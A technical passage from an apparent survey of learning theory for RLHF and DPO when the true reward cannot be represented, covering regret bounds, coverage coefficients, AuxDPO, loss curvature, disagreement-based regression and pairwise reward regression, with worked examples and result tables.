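$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^{\pi^*} - 1\big) + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{2\beta}.$$

With the best $\beta$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*} - 1}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, less than half of the earlier bound. A guarantee for the regularized objective that requires no coverage condition is therefore compatible with the lower bound of $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on plain regret.

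Other recent analyses let the learner collect new feedback while it trains. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that regret from online comparisons grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad family of penalties, including the mixture of χ² and KL. They assume the reward class contains $r^*$.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a learner that observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. It measures the approximation error in the worst-case norm $\varepsilon_\infty$. Over $T$ rounds, this error adds a term of order $T\varepsilon_\infty^2/\beta$ to the regret on the KL-regularized objective. With $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 0.025 per round, up to a constant. The term has no coverage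 multiplier because the norm is a worst case. In problems with $H$ steps, it grows by a factor of $H^3$.

The algorithm adds $\varepsilon_\infty$ to its uncertainty estimate for each reward, so it must be given this error or search over a range of candidate values. Hong and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds hold when the error is small only on average under the policies the learner uses. They also leave open the case of heavy-tailed reward errors, in which a few responses have extremely large errors and a KL penalty alone can fail.

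## RLHF and direct preference optimization when the true reward cannot be represented

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a reward class even though it fits no separate reward model, because every policy it can produce corresponds to a reward function. If the policy class is too small, so is this reward class. Two papers that compare DPO with RLHF under misspecification reach opposite conclusions, largely because one restricts the reward class and the other restricts the policy class.

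### The reward that a policy implies

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of $E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where developers often call $\beta$ the temperature. For a given reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

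Solving this definition for $r$ gives

$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

With this expression for $r$, the objective on a single prompt becomes

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. Conversely, any policy $\pi$ that gives every response a positive probability is optimal for the reward $r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in comparisons. DPO therefore inserts $r_\pi$ into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and maximizes over policies:

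$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_- \mid x)}\right).$$

The implied reward class contains $r^*$, up to a prompt-only term, exactly when $\Pi$ contains $\pi_{r^*}$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that this condition usually fails for a language model. The implied rewards of a model with $d$ parameters form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair.

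DPO's output is the best of all policies for its own implied reward $\hat r$, so the usual regret split applies. Suppose that data are unlimited and that the compared responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $e$ is the root-mean-square error of the implied reward gaps, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \Big(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}-1} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}-1}\Big)\frac{e}{\sqrt2}.$$

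Maximum likelihood keeps $e$ below $\tfrac12\sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ is now defined for the implied class and $\kappa$ is again the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic function. The bound still depends on the learned policy's coverage coefficient, which a KL penalty does not control, so a guarantee in advance requires uniform coverage.

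### A constant error for RLHF and a vanishing one for DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods for linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. A log-linear policy has $\pi_\theta(a \mid x) \propto \exp\langle\psi(x,a),\theta\rangle$, and here the weights $\theta$ have length at most $B$. The analysis assumes that both methods solve their optimization problems exactly. If some linear reward lies within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $r^*$ everywhere, the paper bounds the regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

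$$\text{RLHF:}\quad D + \Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\varepsilon_\infty,$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad D + \frac{\Lambda_P\, d_P}{\beta n} + \min\big\{2\varepsilon_\infty,\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})\big\}.$$

$D$ is the performance lost to the KL penalty, at most $\beta$ times the divergence of the optimal policy from the reference, and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the log-linear policy that best fits $\pi_{r^*}$. Apart from a small regularization, $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ are one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences, for reward and policy features respectively. They are large if the data vary little along even one direction, whether or not the comparator uses it, so keeping them small requires uniform coverage.

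Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has a constant extra error that DPO can avoid. With $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, every term in the DPO bound shrinks as data accumulate, if the divergence in the last term stays bounded.

The RLHF and DPO bounds both measure regret in true reward against the policy that is optimal for $r^*$, but the two methods use different classes. The non-realizable analysis starts by assuming that the policy class contains $\pi_{r^*}$, although the reward class does not contain $r^*$. DPO's implied reward class then contains $r^*$, so DPO has no approximation error at any temperature. The proof of the DPO bound later drops the assumption about the policy class, which is why the divergence from $\pi_{r^*}$ appears in the bound.

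If RLHF and DPO use the same features and the limits on the weights don't bind, they produce the same policy, even with a finite dataset. DPO's loss depends on $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ in the same way as the reward model's loss depends on its weights $\omega$, so the best fit is $\theta = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \hat\omega/\beta$. RLHF finds the same policy when it optimizes the fitted reward $\langle\phi,\hat\omega\rangle$. The two bounds therefore apply to the same policy, and lowering the temperature can't give DPO an advantage.

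The last term of the DPO bound also does not generally vanish. By the identity for the regularized objective, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})$ is the regret of $\pi$ on that objective, and it approaches ordinary regret as $\beta$ goes to zero. Suppose A has a true reward of 0.8 and B has 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and the limit on the weights caps the probability of A at 90%. The best policy in the class then has an ordinary regret of 0.08.

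| $\beta$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})$ | $\beta$ times the divergence | Largest implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 0.077 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 0.080 | 0.0022 |

The divergence grows about as fast as $\beta$ falls, because $\pi_{r^*}$ becomes nearly certain to pick A and no policy in the class can match it. The implied reward class also shrinks, although the true gap stays at 0.8. If the divergence stayed bounded for every small $\beta$, the class would have to contain policies arbitrarily close to optimal, which is most of what the bound was supposed to show. The proof also multiplies this term by a large constant, $e^{2B}$ times the number of responses. This constant bounds the density ratio between any two policies in the class, so it is in effect another uniform coverage coefficient.

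### The multiplier missing from the constant

The error of $2\varepsilon_\infty$ for RLHF has no multiplier, which is surprising given the analysis of linear rewards. The proof splits the reward error at the best linear reward $r^\circ$. It correctly bounds the difference between $r^\circ$ and $r^*$ by $\varepsilon_\infty$ under each policy. For the difference between $r^\circ$ and the fitted reward, it uses the estimation rate from the realizable case. But when no linear reward is exact, maximum likelihood need not converge to $r^\circ$, and the remaining distance does not shrink with $n$.

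An example with one feature shows how much this can matter. Three responses have features 0, 0.1 and 1 and true rewards 0.05, 0.05 and 1. The linear reward with slope 1 is off by at most 0.05, so approximation error adds 0.1 to the regret bound. Annotators compare only the first two responses and choose between them at random, because the two are equally good. The fitted slope is therefore 0, all responses get the same reward, and RLHF returns the reference policy at any temperature. If the reference policy is uniform, its expected reward is 0.37 and its regret is 0.63. The other terms of the bound don't explain this regret, because $\Lambda_R$ is only 10, the estimation term vanishes with unlimited data, and $D$ is negligible for small $\beta$.

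Feature coverage accounts for the whole difference. The residual in the gap between the first two responses is 0.1. The average features of the best policy and the reference policy differ by 0.63, which is 6.3 times the feature difference in the data. Multiplying the residual by this ratio gives 0.63. DPO with a log-linear policy on the same feature also returns the reference policy, so it has the same regret.

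### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which the reward is known exactly and the policy class is limited. With unlimited comparisons, they show that DPO selects the implied reward

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\Pi} \sum_{x,a,b} n_{x,a,b}\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ is the implied reward class, $n_{x,a,b}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ on prompt $x$, and the divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the implied class, as maximum likelihood does for any misspecified reward class. If the class contains $r^*$, the counts don't affect the result. Otherwise, each pair pulls the projection towards its own gap in proportion to its count.

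Gopalan and colleagues' main example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform ($\theta = 0$). The implied rewards are $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0, with $\alpha = \beta\theta$, so the class can't raise the implied reward of the best response without lowering that of the second-best by the same amount. Gopalan and colleagues describe what happens when one kind of pair dominates. Solving the projection for several mixtures of pairs gives the results below, which include the policy's expected reward at $\beta = 1$.

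| Comparisons | Implied rewards | Chance of the best response | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| Second against third only | −2, 2, 0 | 87% | 2.75 |
| First against second only | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 51% | 2.20 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 48% | 2.17 |
| 90% first against third, 5% each other pair | 0.60, −0.60, 0 | 16% | 1.87 |
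| First against third only | 1, −1, 0 | 9% | 1.85 |

In the last two rows, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and does worse than the policy it started from, even though no label is misleading. Annotators correctly prefer the first response to the third, but the class can fit this preference only by increasing $\alpha$, which lowers the second response. If the other two kinds of pairs are equally common, the reversal begins once comparisons of the first response with the third exceed about 65% of the data.

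*The Importance of Online Data* argued that DPO needs global coverage. Gopalan and colleagues conclude from their example that global coverage isn't sufficient either, since DPO fails there even though no policy can choose a response more than three times as often as the uniform reference policy does. But that bound measures coverage by the reference policy, not by the compared responses. If the comparisons include only the first and third responses, the coverage coefficient of a policy that picks the second is infinite. Poor coverage doesn't explain the whole failure, however, because at the 65% threshold the second response still makes up 18% of the compared responses, which keeps the largest density ratio below 6.

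The approximation error explains the rest. Even for uniform pairs, the best implied reward has a root-mean-square gap error $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ of 1, which is half the range of the true rewards. With an error that large, the guarantee is not useful even when the coverage coefficient is small.

Optimizing the true reward within the same policy class at $\beta = 1$ gives $\theta \approx -1$ and an expected reward of 2.42. The paper uses this as its RLHF result, which assumes that the first stage has learned the reward accurately. A reward model limited to the same line of rewards would produce the same policy as DPO. Nika and colleagues assume a policy class rich enough to contain $\pi_{r^*}$ while restricting RLHF's reward class, and Gopalan and colleagues do the reverse. In practice, a reward model and a policy often start from similar language models, and neither assumption is obviously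 more realistic.

### Auxiliary variables

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, uses the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between rewards. For large $\beta$ the policy stays close to the reference, and the RLHF solution is approximately

$$\theta^* = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}F^{\dagger}\,E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^*(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(a \mid x)\big],$$

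where $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of these gradients. Adding a function $\delta$ to the reward leaves this solution unchanged if $E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}] = 0$. AuxDPO fits $r_\pi + \delta$ to the comparisons, with $\delta$ restricted to such functions. Together, the two parts can represent any reward, so the projection error disappears. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently large $\beta$, the policy parameters come arbitrarily close to the RLHF solution.

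In the three-response example, the restriction requires $\delta$ to add the same amount to the first two responses. The true rewards, shifted to 1, 2 and 0, then split into an implied part of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and an auxiliary part of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This split doesn't depend on how often each pair occurs, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. If the data only include comparisons between the first and third responses, they don't determine the reward of the second, so AuxDPO has no unique solution. The method replaces an approximation error with an estimation error, which still depends on coverage. The proof requires the fitted preference probabilities to be right for every pair.

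The practical version adds two variables per comparison, one for each response, and a penalty that approximately enforces the restriction. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three language models, which they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and evaluated on two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage change from the starting model in how often the trained model scores the better response higher.

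| Model | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.3 | 32.4 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.1 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | −8.2 | 18.4 | 11.3 | 22.2 |

The 8B model also generated answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The difference between the two methods was smaller when training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, where accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

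The theory predicts larger gains for smaller policy classes. Results from training only the last block of the network, or a small set of added weights, are consistent with this. The gains from training the full network are harder to explain. Such a network usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses. If the gradients for these responses are linearly independent, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The gains may therefore arise because the penalty enforces the restriction only approximately, or because the policy changes too much for the local analysis to apply. The experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution.

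### A weaker benchmark and the curvature of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses a wider family of methods without relying on the implied-reward derivation. Each method applies some loss to the difference between two log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$, one per response. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO uses a squared loss. Earlier work shows that methods of this kind can't always find the policy that no other policy beats, so the paper uses a weaker comparator $\pi^*$, a policy in the class that minimizes the expected loss separately on every prompt and pair of responses. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, this is $\pi_{r^*}$, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

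If $\xi$ is the learned policy's excess loss over the benchmark, the main theorem gives

$$E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\xi}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\xi}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\,\xi}{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the curvature of the loss and $R$ is the largest difference in log-ratios. The coefficient $C$ compares squared errors in centred log-probabilities under $\pi^*$ and under the data, for policies in the class, so the theorem requires only single-policy coverage. The theorem doesn't need pessimism because the factor $e^R$ accounts for coverage of the learned policy. The paper assumes that log-probabilities lie between $-R/4$ and $R/4$, which limits the density ratio between any two policies to $e^{R/2}$.

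The proof assumes realizability, meaning that $\pi^*$ is in the class. Without this assumption, the proof still works for a pointwise minimizer outside the class, provided that the curvature and coverage conditions extend to that policy. The excess loss then cannot fall below the approximation error measured in loss, which is positive, and the bound multiplies the square root of that error by $\sqrt C$. The comparator's coverage therefore multiplies both approximation error and estimation error, with an additional exponential factor on the last term.

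Agarwal and colleagues tested the role of curvature by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the starting policy. Performance with logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while performance with squared loss rose about as fast and then stayed stable. The table gives the researchers' estimates at the end of training, for which they approximated $R$ by an average over the last batch.

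| Loss | Base policy | $R$ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic ($\beta = 0.1$) | Starting policy (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic ($\beta = 0.1$) | Uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared ($\beta = 0.5$) | Starting policy (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared ($\beta = 0.5$) | Uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

These curvatures are with respect to $\beta$ times the log-ratio difference. For DPO, the factor $e^R/2$ is about $3 \times 10^{31}$, so the bound is too loose to constrain the trained policy, while for IPO the factor is about 54. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply under logistic loss, which keeps decreasing as the gap between them widens, even when the model already ranks a pair correctly. The experiment didn't vary coverage or the size of the policy class, so it supports the prediction about curvature but doesn't test the multiplier.

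Squared loss can also introduce approximation error of its own. For a pair in which annotators prefer the first response with probability $p$, the loss is minimized when the scaled log-ratio difference is $2p - 1$. Under Bradley-Terry, two responses whose rewards differ by 1 have $p = 0.73$ and a target of 0.46. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the two neighbouring targets add up to 0.92, but the target for the outer pair is 0.76. No policy can meet all three targets, even if the class contains every possible policy, because the outer pair's log-ratio difference must equal the sum of the other two. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is the assumption most likely to fail for squared loss, whose preference model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

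## Estimators that remove the multiplier

Even when a reward class contains a function that is accurate everywhere, an ordinary fitting method may choose another that is badly wrong on the responses the policy produces. In that case the multiplier comes from the estimator, and a better estimator can avoid it. Disagreement-based regression avoids the multiplier for classes with a small worst-case error. Regression on reward differences removes the part of the approximation error that depends only on the prompt, so no policy can amplify that part.

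### How least squares amplifies a small error

Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can incur the full factor even when the class has only two functions. Suppose the true value is 0.5 for every input. One function overestimates it by 0.05 everywhere. The other is exact on 99% of the data and overestimates it by 0.499 on the remaining 1%. The policy produces only inputs from that 1%, so the density ratio is 100.

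| Function | Error on the common 99% | Error on the rare 1% | Mean-square error under the data | Mean-square error under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong everywhere | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00250 | 0.0025 |
| Very wrong on 1% | 0 | 0.499 | 0.00249 | 0.249 |
| Average of the two | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.00137 | 0.075 |

With unlimited data, least squares picks the second function because its error under the data is smaller by 0.00001. The second function's squared error under the policy is about 0.25, a hundred times the first function's.

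Several standard alternatives also fail. Audibert's star algorithm, which can mix two members of the class, ends up close to the average in the last row, with a squared error 30 times that of the better function. Minimizing the largest deviation from any label fails when the labels are noisy, even though the class is accurate in that sense. If the label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 0.25 has a largest deviation of 0.75, while a prediction of 0.5 has a largest deviation of only 0.5. Reweighting the data by the density ratio would work in the example, but it requires knowing the policy's distribution in advance, and that distribution depends on the fit when the policy is trained on the fitted reward.

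### Disagreement-based regression

The second function wins only because of its advantage on the common inputs, where both functions are nearly right. Amortila and colleagues therefore compare two functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{|f(x_i) - g(x_i)| \ge \tau\}\,\Big[(f(x_i) - y_i)^2 - (g(x_i) - y_i)^2\Big].$$

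The indicator acts as the filter, and the maximum compares each candidate $f$ with every rival $g$ because it is unknown which member of the class is close to the truth. Subtracting the rival's loss cancels the label noise, which would otherwise make some regions look worse than others.

In the example, let $\tau = 0.15$, three times the worst-case error. The two functions differ by 0.05 on the common inputs and by 0.449 on the rare ones, so the filter keeps only the rare 1%. On those inputs, the second function's squared error is larger by about 0.25, which gives it an objective of about 0.0025 when averaged over all the data. The first function's squared error is never larger than the second's on the filtered data, so its objective is 0 and the method selects it.

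The proof has three steps. Let $\bar f$ be a member of the class within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of the truth, and set $\tau = 3\varepsilon_\infty$.

1. **$\bar f$ loses to no rival in expectation.** Wherever a rival differs from $\bar f$ by at least $3\varepsilon_\infty$, the rival is wrong by at least $2\varepsilon_\infty$ and $\bar f$ by at most $\varepsilon_\infty$. The rival's squared error is therefore higher by at least $3\varepsilon_\infty^2$ at every input that the filter keeps.
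2. **The sample reproduces these comparisons accurately.** The variance of each loss difference is at most 12 times its mean. Bernstein's inequality then shows that the expected difference is at most twice the observed one plus a term of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$, for all rivals at once.
3. **The selected function can barely lose to $\bar f$.** Since $\hat f$ minimizes the objective, its worst comparison is no worse than that of $\bar f$, which is close to zero. This includes the comparison of $\hat f$ with $\bar f$ itself, so the expected loss difference between them is also of order $\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$.

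To move from the data to another distribution, divide the inputs according to the size of the error. Inputs where $\hat f$ is wrong by less than $4\varepsilon_\infty$ contribute at most $16\varepsilon_\infty^2$ to the mean-square error under any distribution. For the other inputs, write the squared error as $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ plus an excess. The first part adds at most another $\varepsilon_\infty^2$, and only the excess needs a density ratio. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

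$$E_{\text{test}}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] \;\le\; 17\,\varepsilon_\infty^2 \;+\; \frac{c\,C_\infty}{n}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

where $f^*$ is the true function and $c$ a universal constant. The coverage coefficient still multiplies the estimation error, but no longer the approximation error. When the class is realizable, the method keeps the usual rate of least squares.

With unlimited data, least squares has a squared error of at most $C_\infty\varepsilon_\infty^2$, so the new guarantee, which has a constant of 17, is better only if the density ratio exceeds 17. For $C_\infty = 100$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 0.05$, the new guarantee limits the root-mean-square error to 0.21, compared with 0.5 for least squares. A threshold of $2\varepsilon_\infty$ lowers the constant to 10, but the estimation error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. The best possible constant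 is unknown.

The learner can choose a threshold without knowing $\varepsilon_\infty$. It tries thresholds that double each time and, at each one, keeps the functions that nearly minimize the objective. It then finds the smallest threshold for which a single function is kept at that threshold and all larger ones, and returns such a function. The guarantee is nearly the same as if the learner had known the error when choosing the threshold. The analyses above give no comparable procedure for confidence sets for misspecified rewards or for χ² penalties. In those analyses, the confidence radius or penalty depends on an error that the developer has to supply.

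### Bellman errors and the type of coverage

The filter also works in the regression on Bellman targets that minimizes the Bellman error. Amortila and colleagues assume that some $\bar f$ in the value class has a Bellman error of at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ everywhere, and that the class contains a function within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of every Bellman image. They also assume that no greedy policy of the class has a density ratio above $C_\infty$. The regret is then at most of the order of

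$$\frac{\varepsilon_\infty}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

while the first term of the standard bound is $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Counting constants, the approximation part falls from about $28\,\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ to $8\,\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ at a density ratio of 100, and the gap widens as coverage gets worse. The learner still needs uniform coverage for the estimation error, because it follows the greedy policy without any pessimism.

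If the number of states is finite and the density ratio is bounded, a learner could eliminate approximation error by estimating rewards and transitions separately for each state and action. But the required sample size would grow with the number of states, whereas for disagreement-based regression it grows only with the logarithm of the size of the function class.

Removing the multiplier requires coverage in terms of density ratios. If coverage holds only in a weaker sense that depends on the function class, such as feature coverage, known lower bounds for linear classes show that efficient learners cannot avoid the multiplier. In the example with one feature, the data contain only $\phi = 1$ and the policy always produces $\phi = 10$. The true rewards there are 0.55 and 4.95, and the worst-case error of the linear class is 0.05. With $\tau = 0.15$ and unlimited data, every slope from 0.475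 to 0.625 minimizes the filtered objective, because the filter ignores small differences on the data and no rival far enough away fits better. A linear model makes these differences ten times larger at $\phi = 10$, so the learner may predict 6.25 there and be wrong by 1.3, compared with 0.55 for least squares.

### Limits for reward models

The worst-case norm is demanding. Suppose the class contained only the function that is wrong by 0.499 on 1% of the data. Its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon_\mu$ would still be 0.05, but any method that has to return a member of the class would make the large error. In the example with responses A and B, where every reward rates the poor response B at least 0.2 above A, the worst-case error is 0.5. The threshold would have to be 1.5, and the filter would discard all the data because rewards between 0 and 1 never differ by that much.

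According to Amortila and colleagues, the method also does not appear to be computationally tractable, mainly because the filter makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex. A program can try all pairs of functions in a small finite class, but a class of a million functions has about a trillion ordered pairs. For a neural network, the filter jumps between 0 and 1 without a gradient that training could follow.

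The theory covers squared loss on numerical labels, but a short derivation, which is not a published theorem, adapts it to human comparisons. We code the annotator's choice as 1 or 0 and use the predicted preference probabilities as the function class. If some reward is within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of $r^*$, its gaps are within $2\varepsilon_\infty$ of the true gaps. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the predicted probabilities are within $\varepsilon_\infty/2$ of the true ones. With unlimited comparisons, the filtered fit then predicts probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most $2.1\,\varepsilon_\infty$ under any policy with a finite density ratio.

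Converting back to rewards multiplies this error by $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the logistic function's smallest slope over the range of possible reward gaps. Simply maximizing the fitted reward gives regret of at most about $21\,\varepsilon_\infty$ when reward gaps never exceed 1, and about $620\,\varepsilon_\infty$ when they can reach 5. These factors don't depend on coverage, but the number of comparisons needed to get close to these bounds does.

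Amortila and colleagues leave a faster procedure, infinite classes and other loss functions as open problems. In a September 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues cite the method for its guarantee against amplification but use other estimators for their own reward models.

### Regression on reward differences

Lee and colleagues study developers who have numerical scores for responses, such as human ratings or the output of an automatic checker. The dataset has $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ scored responses each, or $N = N_xN_a$ scores in total. Pointwise regression fits the scores directly. Pairwise regression fits the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt:

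$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j<k} \Big[\big(f(x_i,a_{ij}) - f(x_i,a_{ik})\big) - \big(r_{ij} - r_{ik}\big)\Big]^2 .$$

With 512 responses per prompt, each prompt has about 131,000 pairs, but an algorithm doesn't have to list them. It can subtract each prompt's average residual and sum the squares, which gives the same objective up to a constant and takes time proportional to the number of responses.

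Earlier experiments did not settle which method is better. Lee and colleagues cite work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality in which pairwise training helped, and work on Atari games in which neither method was consistently better.

Their main assumption is that the true reward has the form

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x),$$

where $f^*$ belongs to the class and $b^*$ can be any function of the prompt. Some prompts may receive high scores whatever the response, for example because they are easy. The class need not be able to represent this, so $\varepsilon_\mu$ can be large. But $b^*$ cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the approximation error in reward differences, $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$, is zero. Pairwise regression therefore faces a realizable problem.

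A two-prompt example shows how pointwise regression can go wrong. Response A scores 0.125 higher than response B on both prompts, and both responses score 0.75 higher on the first prompt than on the second.

| | Share of A in the data | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 25% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Second prompt | 75% | 0.125 | 0 |
| Average score in the data | | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

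B has the higher average because it appears mostly on the prompt where all scores are high. The class contains the correct function $f^*$, which gives A 0.125 and B 0, and another function that gives each response its average score. The second function has a mean-square error of 0.105, compared with 0.281 for $f^*$, so pointwise regression selects the second function and the greedy policy loses 0.125 on each prompt. The probability of this outcome approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of sampled prompts grows. Pairwise regression identifies $f^*$ once one sampled prompt has both responses.

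The failure occurs only if the prompt's offset is correlated with the responses in the data. If the offset is unrelated to the response features, pointwise regression can recover the reward gaps even when $\varepsilon_\mu$ is large.

### Bounds for finite and linear classes

Both bounds are for the centred error, the error that remains after subtracting its average on each prompt under the data distribution. This is the part that affects the ranking of responses. Let $e_c$ be its root mean square, $B$ the largest absolute value of any function in the class, $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward, and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the noise variance. For a finite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

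$$\text{pointwise:}\quad e_c^2 \le 2\varepsilon_\mu^2 + \left(\frac{22B^2 + 4BR_{\max}}{N_x} + \frac{18\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

$$\text{pairwise:}\quad e_c^2 \le \frac83\left(\frac{7B^2}{N_x} + \frac{12\sigma^2 + 8BR_{\max}}{N}\right)\log\frac{2|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

The pairwise bound has no approximation term. If $\varepsilon_\mu$ is 0.3, the pointwise bound never falls below 0.18, however large the dataset. The $R_{\max}$ term in the pairwise bound also shrinks with the total number of scores instead of the number of prompts, which helps when offsets between prompts are much larger than the differences between responses. The remaining $B^2/N_x$ term reflects variation between prompts, so adding responses to the same prompts does not reduce it.

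For linear classes with $d$ features, differencing has a cost. If there are enough prompts, then up to constants and logarithms

$$\text{pointwise:}\quad e_c^2 \lesssim \varepsilon_\mu^2 + M + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{pairwise:}\quad e_c^2 \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 d_c}{N} + \frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_c^2 d_c}{N^2}.$$

The term $M$ stands for further misspecification terms, which vanish when the class contains $r^*$ and shrink as the number of prompts grows. The dimension $d_c \le d$ is the number of feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt. The constant $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme a single response can be in the raw features, relative to typical variation, and $\alpha_c$ measures the same for feature differences.

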